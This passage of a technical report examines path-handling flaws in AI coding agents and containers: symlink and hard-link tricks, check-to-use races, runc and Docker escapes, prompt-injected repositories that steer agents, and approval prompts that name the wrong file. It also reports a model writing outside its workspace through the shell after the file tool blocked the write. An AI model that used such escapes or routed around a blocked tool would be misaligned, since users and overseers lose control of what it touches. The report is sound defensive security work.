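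Reilly's account of IIS suggests a way to break this pattern. During a security review in 2002, the team decided that the code for converting web addresses to canonical form was too complicated. Reilly rewrote it as part of a new component that received every request, and added many tests. This approach is close to what Anderson had asked of a reference monitor. Reilly knew of no later flaws in how IIS handled addresses, though this is one developer's recollection and Reilly left the team in 2004. Reilly was "gobsmacked" that Apache lacked robust tests for traversal in 2021, more than twenty years after the attack first appeared.

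### Hard links

None of the agent flaws above involved a hard link, but agents may still mishandle them, because the standard fix for symlinks, resolving the path, does not catch hard links.

MITRE's CWE-59 entry lists an older program that checked for symlinks but still let an attacker overwrite files through a hard link. In another listed case, the audit log recorded the hard link's name instead of the file's usual name, so searching the log for the usual name would have found nothing.

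Git does not store hard links, so a cloned repository can't include one the way it can a symlink. Some archive formats do store them, and an agent or another program with enough access can create one.

Comparing file identity suits a denylist but is less useful for a rule that keeps an agent inside a folder, because a file hard-linked into the folder has an entry there. The check could refuse to open any file with more than one directory entry, but that would also block some legitimate work, since certain package managers use hard links to share one stored copy of a library among several projects.

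Another option is to keep the workspace on its own filesystem, which prevents hard links to files elsewhere. In 2000, the CERT Coordination Center similarly suggested that IIS administrators move the web folder to a separate volume, which relative paths could not leave, but warned that this gave only very limited protection. The same caution applies to agents, because symlinks can cross filesystems.

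### Severity and what an attacker needed

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10. Version 4.0 has been replacing the 3.x versions, and many flaws have scores under both. In the table, a "steered agent" is one that follows an attacker's instructions, usually because of a prompt injection.

| Flaw | Product | Fix | CVSS 4.0 | CVSS 3.x | What the attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
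| CVE-2024-32002 | Git | 2.45.1 and older lines, May 14, 2024 | – | 9.0 | A hostile repository |
| CVE-2025-53110 | MCP filesystem server | 2025.7.1, July 1, 2025 | 7.3 | – | Neither, but a folder with a matching name |
| CVE-2025-53109 | MCP filesystem server | 2025.7.1, July 1, 2025 | 7.3 | – | Neither, but a symlink in an allowed folder |
| CVE-2025-54794 | Claude Code | 0.2.111, advisory August 4, 2025 | 7.7 | 9.1 | A steered agent and a folder with a matching name |
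| CVE-2025-59829 | Claude Code | 1.0.120, advisory October 3, 2025 | 2.3 | 6.5 | Neither, but a symlink to a denied file |
| CVE-2026-25724 | Claude Code | 2.1.7, advisory February 6, 2026 | 2.3 | 7.5 | Neither, but a symlink to a denied file |
| CVE-2026-50549 | Cursor | 3.0, advisory June 25, 2026 | 9.3 | – | A steered agent |

The score for Git comes from Chainguard's *CVE-2024-32002*. For the MCP symlink flaw, OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) gives 7.3, but Beber rated it 8.4 in a post reproduced by Intruder, a vulnerability monitoring service. *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) and *CVE-2026-25724* (2026), both from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, give both scores for two of the Claude Code flaws.

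The largest disagreements concern Claude Code's deny rules. OSV's *GHSA-66m2-gx93-v996* (2025) gives CVE-2025-59829 a score of 2.3, or "low", and rates the loss of confidentiality as low. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-59829*, from Croatia's national response team, gives it 6.5 under the older system and rates the same loss as high. The higher rating is easier to defend for this type of flaw, because people write deny rules for the files they least want an agent to read, and one leaked password can do far more harm than a leak of the rest of the project. A company that handled advisories in order of their 4.0 scores would have left both deny-rule flaws until last.

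Those two flaws could also do harm without an attacker. Suppose a developer kept the company's credentials in one folder, denied Claude Code access to the files in it, and put a symlink to one of those files in each project so that the project's programs could load it. Before the fixes, Claude Code could have opened the link during an ordinary task and read the credentials into its session.

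## Races, mount points and containers

A program can resolve every link in a path, compare the result correctly with a rule, and still let an agent reach the wrong file. The path may lead to a different file by the time the program uses it, or the programs that check and open the path may have different views of the filesystem. Both problems are older than coding agents and have caused flaws in the containers that people now use to confine agents.

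### The interval between check and use

Programs often check a file and open it in two separate steps, which can lead to a check-to-use race. Suppose an agent asks to write to /work/app/notes.txt, and the harness finds an ordinary file in the workspace and approves the request. If another process replaces notes.txt with a symlink before the harness opens the path, the harness writes to the link's target instead, even though the check was correct when it ran.

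Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, divided the flaw into two conditions, both of which an attacker needs. The programming condition holds if a program performs two operations and the second relies on what the first found. The environmental condition holds if someone untrusted can change what the file name refers to between the two operations.

To test the second condition, let w(I, o) be true if an untrusted user can change what the name o leads to during the interval I. For a path that runs through the folders d1 to dn to a file f:

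*w(I, d1/d2/…/dn/f) = w(I, d1) or w(I, d2) or … or w(I, dn) or w(I, f)*

A path is unreliable if any part of it can be changed. If one part is a symlink, every folder in the symlink's target path counts as a part too.

A coding agent can create and rename files throughout its workspace, so the environmental condition holds for nearly every path there. The model waits while the harness checks and opens a file, but a process the agent started earlier may still be running and could change the path between the two steps. The harness developer therefore has to remove the programming condition.

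Unix resolves a path again each time a program uses it, but opening a file gives the program a file descriptor, a number that refers directly to the open file even if someone later renames or replaces it. Bishop and Dilger concluded that a race can occur between two operations that use the same path, but that nobody can redirect the second operation if both use the same descriptor.

Bishop and Dilger also wrote a tool that searched source code for pairs of operations on the same path. In sendmail, a widely used mail program that ran with full system privileges, the tool reported 24 possible race conditions. They confirmed five by hand, including one that let a user make other people's confidential files or mail readable. Sendmail 8.7 fixed that flaw by changing the file's permissions through its descriptor instead of its path. Better tools could reduce the false alarms, but Bishop and Dilger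 showed that no tool can decide for every program whether it contains such a flaw.

### Failed fixes in an early sandbox

Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) describes the races that came up in building Janus, a sandbox that worked somewhat like an agent's harness. When a confined program asked the operating system to open a file, Janus paused the program, compared the request with a policy, and allowed or refused it. If Janus allowed the request, the operating system then resolved the path itself, which left an interval between the check and the resolution.

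Resolving the path to canonical form first did not help, because another process could still turn part of the canonical path into a symlink. Garfinkel then went through three stricter rules:

- Janus could stop the program from creating symlinks to forbidden files. This overlooked links that were already on the disk, which the program could rename.
- Janus could stop it from creating or renaming any symlink. This overlooked relative links, whose targets can change when someone renames a folder.
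- Janus could refuse to open symlinks. The operating system's option for this applied only to the last part of a path, so it missed links in the folders before it.

Some races involved no symlink. If another process moved the program's working directory while Janus was checking a relative path, the path could lead outside the permitted area.

Garfinkel doubted that any set of forbidden operations could solve the problem in general. The proposed alternatives were to make the program open a path one folder at a time, in a pattern that Janus could verify, or to route all its file access through a trusted helper process. Janus still could not support programs with several threads, because threads can share a working directory, and one thread can change it while Janus is examining another's request.

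### Races between an agent's tool calls

Researchers have studied these races in agents much less than they have studied prompt injection. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (July 2026) found only two papers on the subject. One covered ten open-source browser agents and found the race common, because a web page can change between an agent's plan and its action.

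The other paper, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), studied the interval between tool calls. An agent might look at a calendar, take a second or two to generate its next step, and then book a slot that someone else has just filled. Lilienthal and Hong started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tools. They removed the prompt injection tasks and those needing fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They labeled 56 of these by hand as potentially vulnerable because a later call relied on something an earlier call had read.

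Three defenses were tested on an agent using GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's prompt to discourage plans that check first and act later reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. Fusing two risky calls into one operation shortened the average interval between check and action in the Slack tasks from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. With all three defenses in place, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the interval fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds.

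The 12% is hard to reconcile with the hand labels, which marked 55 of 66 plans as vulnerable. It may count only the cases the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 is about eight, which is 12% of 66. If so, the fall to 8% is little evidence about the many cases the monitor missed. Lilienthal and Hong also counted opportunities for attack without carrying out any attacks, and their tasks did not involve races over file paths.

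The shorter interval is the clearest gain, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only a very short one.

### The OpenClaw race

OpenClaw is an open-source framework for personal assistants that manage email, calendars and other tasks from a chat app. It can run less trusted sessions in a Docker container meant to isolate them from the host computer. *Escaping the Agent*, published by the security company Snyk on February 26, 2026, disclosed a race condition in how OpenClaw handled file paths for those sessions.

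OpenClaw's file tools ran on the host, outside the container. They checked that a requested path stayed in the workspace and contained no symlinks, and then opened the file by its path. Code in the container could change what the path led to between these two steps. A sandboxed session could therefore read or overwrite files on the host, even if the user had set its workspace access to read-only or none. About a quarter of Snyk's attempts to exploit this succeeded.

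Snyk rejected adding more checks because they would shorten the interval between checking a path and using it without removing it. It preferred opening the path one folder at a time through descriptors, but Node.js, which OpenClaw runs on, does not provide the necessary call. The fix instead moved the file operations into the container. If a path changes there, the operation may still reach the wrong file, but the path resolves in the container's filesystem rather than the host's.

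More races of this type followed in other parts of OpenClaw. GitLab's *GHSA-x82f-27x3-q89c* (2026) describes one in how it writes files, and GitLab's *GHSA-7xmq-g46g-f8pv* (2026) describes one in how it handles media files. Both advisories appeared on March 2, and version 2026.3.1 fixed the two flaws. GitLab's *GHSA-xvx8-77m6-gwg6* lists another, which was fixed in 2026.3.11, and OSV's *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* (2026) lists one that was fixed in 2026.4.22. Fixing one piece of code that opened files did not fix the others, as was also the case with Claude Code's deny rules.

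The severity of a race is also hard to rate. OSV's *GHSA-9p3r-hh9g-5cmg* (2026), on a race in OpenClaw's remote sandbox, gives a score of 8.2 under CVSS 3.1, with the attack rated as complex, and 9.4 under CVSS 4.0, with the attack rated as simple.

### How a container gets its own filesystem

A container is a group of processes that have their own view of the machine, provided by the Linux kernel. It usually starts from an image, a package of the files a program needs. Software called a container runtime attaches those files at a mount point, adds devices and any folders the user wants to share, then makes the image the root of the container's file tree. From then on, "/" means the top of the image for every process inside, and /etc/passwd is the image's own password file. Host files that nobody has shared have no path in the container.

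The same path can therefore lead to one object for a checker on the host and another for a process in the container. Janus had this problem on a smaller scale, because a confined program could have a different root from Janus itself. Some paths also depend on which process uses them. On Linux, /proc/self describes the process that accesses it, so a path through that folder could resolve differently for Janus than for the program it was checking. Janus's developers first wrote their own code for resolving paths and got it wrong. They then had the kernel resolve each path from the confined program's point of view, which also made their policy code several hundred lines shorter.

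A container runtime has to work with both views. It runs on the host, often with full privileges, but during setup it must find mount points inside the image. Whoever made the image chose its folders and symlinks, and one of those symlinks may lead the runtime to the wrong location. Like Hardy's compiler, the runtime then uses its own permissions on a name that someone else controls.

The /proc folder makes such mistakes more dangerous. Its files are an interface to the kernel, and containers share the host's kernel. A write to certain files in /proc can crash the whole machine or let a program escape its container, so the runtime hides those files or makes them read-only.

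According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025), runc is the default runtime under Docker, Podman and Kubernetes. A flaw in runc therefore affects a large share of the world's containers.

### Container escapes from 2019 to 2025

Of six patched flaws in these designs, four were naming errors, in which a program relied on a path that led to the wrong object. In the other two, a mishandled file descriptor gave the container access to something on the host.

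| Flaw | Disclosed | What went wrong | Naming error? | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-5736 | February 2019 | A container could overwrite the host's copy of runc | No | Docker 18.09.2 |
| CVE-2018-15664 | May 2019 | Docker resolved a path, then used it after it could have changed | Yes | Docker 18.09.7 |
| CVE-2024-21626 | January 2024 | A new process could start in a folder on the host | No | runc 1.1.12 |
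| CVE-2025-31133 | November 2025 | runc trusted the path of the device it used to hide files | Yes | runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 |
| CVE-2025-52565 | November 2025 | runc trusted the path of a console device | Yes | The same releases |
| CVE-2025-52881 | November 2025 | runc checked what kind of file it was writing to, but not which file | Yes | The same releases |

Docker has a command that copies files between a container and the host. Sarai (2019) explained in *CVE-2018-15664* that Docker resolved the requested path as though it were inside the container, then used the result a little later on the host with full privileges. If a process in the container added a symlink to the path in between, the copy could read or write any file on the host.

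Aleksa Sarai, an engineer at the Linux company SUSE who also maintains runc, had helped fix related bugs in the same command in 2014. A Docker developer had also mentioned the possibility of this race but thought the interval was too short to exploit. Sarai's test, which tried to read a host file, won the race in fewer than 1% of attempts but took only about ten seconds to succeed.

Writing to the host was easier. Docker restricted its view to one folder while unpacking the copied files, but a container could influence which folder Docker used, so it could be the wrong one. Docker released a fix on June 27, 2019, a month after the disclosure. Until then, users could prevent the race by stopping a container before copying, as Red Hat's *CVE-2018-15664 docker* advised, because a stopped container has no process that could change the path.

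**A container may be able to reach a host file without a path to it.** The runc flaw of February 2019 let a malicious container overwrite the host's runc program and so run code as the host's administrator. Canonical's *CVE-2019-5736* (2019) attributes the flaw to mishandling a file descriptor. A better path check would not have helped, because the container could reach the host's program through the running runc process. The patch made runc run from a copy of itself, so the container never had access to the original.

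Sarai (2019), in *CVE-2019-5736*, reported that two other container systems, LXC and Apache Mesos, were vulnerable. The default AppArmor policy did not block the attack, but a correctly configured user namespace did, because the administrator account inside the container was not the administrator on the host.

The January 2024 flaw had a similar cause. Sarai (2024), in *runc*, traced it to a file descriptor that runc had opened for its own use and failed to close in time. OSV's *CVE-2024-21626* (2024) states that a new process in the container could have a working directory in the host's filesystem. The process's relative paths would then start from that directory, even though the container's root was set up correctly.

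File descriptors help prevent races because they keep referring to the same object. The same property makes a leaked descriptor dangerous, because it still refers to a host folder after the runtime has given the container a new root. One patch made runc check that the working directory was inside the container, but a different form of attack got around simple checks. Sarai judged that the only complete defense was to close every descriptor the container did not need.

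**A program has to check which object it has found at a path.** The three flaws of November 2025 all let an attacker bypass runc's limits on writing to /proc. To hide a sensitive file there, runc mounted the container's null device, a special file that always appears empty, on top of it. runc located the device by its path. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, explained that if an attacker had replaced the device with a symlink, runc mounted the link's target instead and left it writable. If the device was missing, runc ignored the error and left the sensitive file exposed, much as Cursor's check let a write through when it could not resolve a path. runc's handling of the console device had nearly the same flaw.

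CVE-2025-52881 bypassed an earlier fix in runc. When runc starts a container, it writes a label to a file in /proc that determines which AppArmor or SELinux restrictions apply. Attackers had previously tricked it into writing the label to a dummy file, where it had no effect. The developers responded by checking that the destination was a genuine /proc file, but an attacker could still redirect the write to a different file in /proc. The maintainers knew this and had discussed it publicly, and they were still working on a fuller fix when others reported the flaw.

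The releases of November 5, 2025 contained more than 20 patches, and the developers reviewed every write operation in runc for the same mistake. Sarai said the errors were very easy to make. Two other runtimes, youki and crun, appeared to have similar flaws, and their developers were preparing patches.

To exploit the 2025 flaws, an attacker must get someone to start a container with a custom mount configuration, for instance from a malicious image or Dockerfile (a text file of instructions for building an image). CNCF considers the risk much lower for organizations that run only images they have vetted. Agent users have reason to be careful, because a downloaded project may include its own Dockerfile, and building the agent's container from it gives the project's author some influence over how the runtime sets up the mounts.

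User namespaces block the 2019 attack and prevent harmful writes to /proc through two of the 2025 flaws. For CVE-2025-52881, Sarai recommended going further and running runc itself without administrator rights. These measures limit what a program can do after following a wrong path, but they do not correct the path.

### Folders shared with a virtual machine

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it separates an agent from the host more thoroughly than an ordinary container does. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine. Cowork mounts the user's chosen workspace and a settings folder there, and the rest of the host's files are invisible from inside. The workspace can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete.

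A symlink in the shared folder can lead to different files on the host and in the virtual machine. Anthropic warns that software must resolve symlinks before it validates a path, in shared folders as elsewhere. Suppose the workspace contains a link to /home/ana/taxes. A program in the virtual machine looks for that path in the machine's own filesystem and probably finds nothing, but a program on the host finds Ana's tax records. If the host program validates the path before resolving the link, it opens the records.

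The host must do the steps in the right order, but this still leaves a gap between the check and the use. If code in the virtual machine can write to the folder, it may be able to change a link after the host has resolved it, as in the Docker and OpenClaw races. A read-only mount prevents this because code in the virtual machine cannot change any names in the folder, but the host still needs to resolve links that were already there.

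A virtual machine limits file access only for the parts of an agent that run inside it. Anthropic moved Cowork's local MCP servers out to the host, where they now run like any other program the user has installed, so the virtual machine no longer limits which files they can open. Administrators decide which servers to allow.

### Repairs and what they leave uncovered

Developers have three standard ways to keep a path from changing between check and use.

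One way to prevent a race between checking a path and using it is to open the file once, check the opened file, and do all further work through the same descriptor. Renaming or replacing the file then has no effect on the operation. But the contents can still change, so a program that approves a script after reading it may run a different version if someone edits the file in the meantime. The check also has to compare file identity, or it will miss hard links.

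A program can reach a file safely by opening the first folder, using that folder's descriptor to open the next one, and stopping if it meets a symlink. This closes the gap in Garfinkel's third rule, which covered only the last part of the path. In Commey's trials of an agent sandbox, swapping a folder for a link succeeded every time when neither this method nor a second defense was in place, and never when at least one was.

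Many projects contain legitimate symlinks, so a program that refuses all symlinks will fail on ordinary work. The runc developers had a milder version of this problem in 2025, when their patches stopped accepting mount targets with symlinks to nonexistent paths. They considered such links rare and hard to handle safely, but restored support after more than one distributor reported problems. Refusing symlinks also does not by itself detect hard links or mount points.

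In the third repair, the program gives the kernel a descriptor for a folder and asks it to resolve a path without leaving that folder. Links that stay inside the folder still work, and the kernel resolves the path and opens the file in one operation. Sarai, who disclosed the Docker race in 2019, was already working on kernel patches for this at the time, and runc now relies on openat2, a Linux call of this kind.

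This can cause failures on busy machines. If another process renames or mounts something while the kernel is following a path that includes a parent folder, the kernel may stop and return an error that means the program should try again. At first runc stopped after 32 attempts, and some companies testing the 2025 patches found that containers failed to start, with a warning about a possible attack. Sarai put the failure rate at around 3% in the worst case. The released version allowed more attempts and added a time limit, and some of those companies then saw almost no failures.

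Confining a path to a folder does not control which file in that folder it reaches, so forbidden files in the workspace and hard links need their own checks. If someone has mounted an outside folder inside the workspace, its contents count as part of the workspace unless the program tells the kernel not to cross mount points.

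## Approval prompts that name the wrong file

A person's review of a permission prompt can fail in the same way as a software check. Suppose Ana's agent asks to edit settings.json in her project, and she agrees. If settings.json is a symlink to a file elsewhere in her home folder, the operating system follows the link and changes that other file, which Ana never saw.

### GhostApproval

Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on July 8, 2026, reports tests of six coding assistants: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf. In each test, a project from a stranger contained a symlink that looked like an ordinary settings file but led to a sensitive file outside the workspace. The project also included instructions telling the agent to edit the apparent settings file. All six assistants followed the link, and in the worst case the edit would have let an attacker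 log in to the developer's computer.

| Product | What the user saw | Vendor's response | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo option after the write | Treated it as a vulnerability (CVE-2026-12958) | Language server 1.69.0, May 27, 2026 |
| Cursor | A proposed change under the link's path | Treated it as a vulnerability (CVE-2026-50549) | Version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A permission prompt with the link's path | Treated it as a vulnerability, CVE undecided | May 22, 2026 |
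| Claude Code | A permission prompt with the link's name | Outside its threat model | Later versions warn about the target |
| Augment and Windsurf | No choice before the write | Acknowledged the reports | None announced by July 8, 2026 |

The table shows two faults. In Cursor, Antigravity and Claude Code, the user could refuse the edit but wasn't told which file it would really change. Amazon Q Developer, Augment and Windsurf changed the file before the user could refuse, so a more accurate prompt would have come too late. An undo button restores the file, but an attacker may already have used the change.

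The AWS security bulletin *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes Amazon's flaw as missing symlink validation and lists no workaround except updating. Cursor's flaw was the faulty path check described earlier.

Wiz classified the misleading prompts under CWE-451, MITRE's entry for user interfaces that misrepresent critical information. Misleading the user is a separate error from following the link, because a program could follow symlinks by design and still show the user where each one leads.

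### What the model wrote and what the prompt showed

In several of the tests, the model's written reasoning identified the real target, or at least what kind of file it was. Wiz quotes Claude Code's reasoning as noting that the file was a symlink to Claude's own settings, while the prompt asked only, "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" Amazon Q Developer's reasoning also identified the symlink before the write went ahead. (Wiz attributes one further remark, about a shell configuration file, to Claude Code in one passage and to Augment in another, so it is unclear which product produced it.)

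Wiz summarizes this as "The agent knew. The user didn't." It can be explained without the concealment that wording suggests. The model can recognize a file from its contents after reading it, but the harness generates the approval prompt, and it apparently took the filename from the path in the tool call without checking what the path pointed to. Nothing in that arrangement passes the model's observation on to the user.

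The harness can resolve the path itself and get the same answer every time. Copying the model's reasoning into the approval prompt would be a poor fix, because the model may not notice the symlink, and text planted in the project may influence what it writes.

### SymJack

*SymJack* (Utevsky, 2026), written for the security company Adversa AI, reported a related attack six weeks before Wiz published. It worked against command-line agents from Anthropic, Google, Cursor, GitHub and xAI. The user approved what looked like a routine copy of a video file, but the copy overwrote the agent's own configuration through a symlink. The attacker's program ran the next time the agent started.

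SymJack used a shell command instead of a file-editing tool, so a warning added only to the prompt for edits would not have appeared. The prompt accurately displayed the text of the command, but that text did not show where the copy would end up.

Agents on build servers often run with automatic approval because nobody is there to answer prompts. Utevsky reports that the attack needed no click in that setting, so a better prompt would not protect those users.

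Anthropic rejected the report as out of scope, but Utevsky found that the approval prompt changed between versions 2.1.128 and 2.1.129 of Claude Code. Only the newer version warned about Claude Code's configuration files. Utevsky writes that the new prompt showed the real destination, but according to a more detailed comparison in the same article, it did not always do so.

Google declined the report, reasoning that a user who downloads a hostile project and approves a command is attacking their own machine. Cursor closed it as a duplicate of an earlier symlink report. The other two companies had not replied when Utevsky published on May 26, 2026.

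### Who is responsible for a misled approval

Anthropic gave Wiz a similar answer in February. It said the attack fell outside Claude Code's threat model, the set of attacks the product is meant to resist, because the user had confirmed that they trusted the folder at the start of the session and then explicitly approved the edit. Wiz replied that informed consent requires accurate information, so a user who approves a prompt naming the wrong file has not given it.

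Anthropic's first premise, about trusting the folder, is consistent with its other decisions. When project settings could run code before the user had answered the trust question, Anthropic treated this as a vulnerability and delayed loading the settings. It also fixed the October 2025 deny-rule flaw, which, according to GitLab, involved a file the user had explicitly denied access to. On this view, users who trust a folder are responsible for its contents, but any deny rules they have written still apply.

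Another argument for the premise is that an accurate prompt would still leave someone who trusts a hostile project exposed in many other ways, since running its tests or installing its packages runs code that its author chose. Anthropic notes that developers already install packages from untrusted sources several times a week.

The trust question comes before the user has seen much of the project. Anthropic's example of a risky start is a developer who downloads a repository to review someone else's proposed change and opens the folder to judge what is in it. The wording of the question matters too. Check Point Research's *RCE and API Token Exfiltration Through Claude Code Project Files* found that Anthropic had responded to an earlier report by making the dialog more explicit about commands a project could run. According to Utevsky, later versions dropped that warning.

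Trusting a folder also does not necessarily mean trusting files outside it, where these edits were made. AWS took a different view of trust, assigning a CVE number to a second flaw in the same bulletin even though exploiting it required the user to trust the workspace.

The second premise, that the user approved the edit, is weaker. Anthropic says it could rely on prompts in Claude Code because the typical user is a developer with the expertise to judge what the agent is attempting. But that expertise only helps users judge what the prompt shows them. The harness can find a link's target with one lookup, while the user would have to inspect every file by hand before each approval, which would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

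Wiz's principle also needs a limit, because no prompt can list everything a test suite will do when it runs. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a short, routine-looking command that runs whatever code a setup script contains. It is reasonable to expect the prompt to show whatever the harness can determine beforehand. That includes a symlink's target, which the harness can easily resolve.

Wiz also points out that most of the vendors, including Google, Amazon and Cursor, fixed the problem, but this is weak support. Google deployed its fix for Antigravity in the same week that Utevsky published Google's refusal to treat SymJack as a flaw, so even one company's responses don't settle whether this kind of problem counts as a flaw. Google also owns Wiz, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique*.

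Wiz has the better argument about what the prompt should show, and Claude Code now does roughly what Wiz recommends. Anthropic's position is more persuasive as a reason to rate the flaw as less severe than one that needs no approval.

### When the warning shipped

On July 7, Anthropic told Wiz that the prompt for edits had included a symlink warning since version 2.1.32, released on February 5, 2026, nine days before Wiz submitted its report. Anthropic said the warning came from an internal review. However, Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as the one it tested, and the prompt it quotes contains only the link's name.

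The two accounts are hard to reconcile from public evidence. The warning may have appeared in a part of the dialog that Wiz did not quote, or it may not have covered the kind of target Wiz used. Anthropic's release notes for February 5 do not mention a symlink warning, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.129*, a copy of the notes for the version in which Utevsky saw the prompt change, does not mention that change either.

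Two other entries show that the work was unfinished in early February. In version 2.1.49, released five days after Wiz's report, Anthropic changed path-safety prompts to include the reason for a restriction "instead of a bare prompt with no context". So a warning may well have existed when Wiz ran its tests but explained little. An early March release fixed a flaw that let Claude Code, in the mode that accepts edits automatically, create files outside the working directory through a symlinked folder.

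### How closely people read prompts

Even a prompt with the right file name helps only if someone reads it. Anthropic's figure that users approved about 93% of permission prompts is often cited as evidence that users don't read them. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026), a post announcing that a model can now review some requests instead of the user, reports an even higher figure for Amazon's coding agent Kiro. In one week of interactive command-line sessions, 15.8% of Kiro's tool calls triggered a permission request, and users approved 97.1% of these requests, so they refused about one tool call in 220.

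A high approval rate doesn't show how often users approve harmful requests. If 70 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves exactly 93%. Someone who approves 93% at random has the same rate but lets through about 65 of the 70 harmful requests. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how many harmful requests users approved, and neither company has published that. The separate observation that users paid less attention as prompts accumulated is more worrying, but Anthropic gives no number for it.

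The 93% figure says even less about misleading prompts, because a careful reader of the prompt in Wiz's test would have approved it too.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, of whom 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. It was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who knew of none (43%). That gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear of and how casually they approve actions.

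Developers who inspected diffs, line-by-line displays of what a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. The survey relied on self-reports and cannot show that inspecting diffs made developers more careful. In Wiz's test of Cursor, even the diff appeared under the link's name.

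Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of the 290 public reports they studied. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command without its effect on files. A few reports involved both.

Suppose 30% of users read a given prompt closely, and 80% of those would refuse an edit to their login settings if they saw that target. An accurate prompt would then stop about 24% of attacks, and a misleading one almost none. That improvement is worth having, but most attacks would still need another defense. The share of users who read the prompt closely matters as much as the share of those readers who would refuse.

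Asking less often is one way to raise that number. Anthropic's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for running scientific workflows with agents. The platform lets agents edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking, but always asks before they write elsewhere in the home folder, partly because a write there could change the agent's own permissions. Letting agents edit some folders without asking makes path resolution more important. If a symlink in one of those folders points to a file elsewhere in the home folder, a harness that checks the link's location instead of its target would allow the edit without a prompt.

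### Tying an approval to one file

A prompt that shows the correct target can still go out of date. The races described earlier relied on gaps of a second or less, but a user may take minutes to answer a prompt. If a background process changes the link during that time, the agent edits a different file from the one the user approved.

The remedy is to tie the approval to the file itself. The harness resolves the path, opens the file, and shows the user the file's canonical path and the proposed change. After the user agrees, the harness writes through the same descriptor, or checks before writing that the path still leads to the same file number on the same filesystem. If anything has changed, it asks again. For a file that doesn't exist yet, the approval can cover creating one name in one particular folder, and lapse if something else appears under that name first.

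A denylist based on file identity can fail because an editor may save a document as a new file, which the old rule doesn't cover. When an approval is tied to file identity, the same event only means the user is asked again. Hard links are still a problem because the canonical path can be correct without showing that the file also has an entry in a more sensitive place, so the prompt should mention when other entries exist.

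The approval should also expire after one use. Someone who approves an edit has judged only the current file and change, but a saved approval for a path also covers whatever the path leads to later. According to Anthropic, when a user chooses "don't ask again" in Claude Code, the approval lasts until the end of the session for file edits, and permanently for a shell command in the same project. brewpirate's *Rule grammar*, an unofficial guide to Claude Code's permission rules, says that an allow rule applies to a symlink only when both the link and its target match. A saved allow rule for a folder therefore doesn't cover a link that someone later points outside the folder, but it still covers the link if it points to a different file inside.

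Claude Code's approvals have become somewhat narrower. Anthropic says the tool offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything that choice would allow. Since October 30, 2026, users also can't approve a recently blocked call unless they can read it in full.

Single-use approvals mean more prompts, so it makes sense to reserve them for edits to files outside the workspace or to the agent's own settings. Some users may prefer to block edits outside the workspace entirely. The October 30 release added a setting that makes Claude Code's file-editing tools refuse any path outside the working directories, even if the user would have approved it. The setting does not cover shell commands.

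## Shell commands, child processes and environment variables

When a restriction applies only to an agent's editing tool, other programs the agent starts may still change the file. Suppose Ana forbids her agent to edit prices.csv. The harness refuses if the model calls the editing tool with that path, but the model can use the shell to run the project's import script, which normally rewrites prices.csv. The command names only the script, so the harness has no data file path to compare with Ana's rule. The operating system receives the path, but it applies only Ana's own file permissions, which allow the edit.

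Developers can check the text of each command before it runs, or confine the process that runs it, for example in a sandbox. Checking the text requires predicting what the command will do, while confinement applies when a process tries to open a file.

### One write by four routes

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested where Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, enforce path-based limits. They tried to write a harmless marker file outside the workspace through the file tool, a shell command, a symlink and a relative path. A script issued the tool calls in place of the model, so the results show what each product blocks regardless of what a model decides. They tested each product in its default mode, a mode that accepts file edits automatically, and a bypass mode that skips approval.

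| Product | What held in default and edit-accepting modes | File tool in bypass mode | Shell in bypass mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Operating-system sandbox | Did not refuse the write | Wrote the file |
| Claude Code | Approval prompt | Did not refuse the write | Wrote the file |
| Gemini CLI | File tool's path check | Refused, including through symlinks and relative paths | Wrote the file |

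Bypass mode exists to remove limits, so a successful write in that mode is not in itself a flaw. Gemini CLI's result is the most informative, because its file tool handled symlinks and relative paths correctly but its shell could still reach the same location. When a real model made the decisions, it wrote the file through Gemini CLI's shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. With only five runs, this result is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%, by Li and colleagues' calculation.

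In the default mode, Codex and Claude Code both blocked the write to the file. Codex's sandbox works without user supervision, while Claude Code's protection depends on how the user answers its prompt.

### Checking the text of a command

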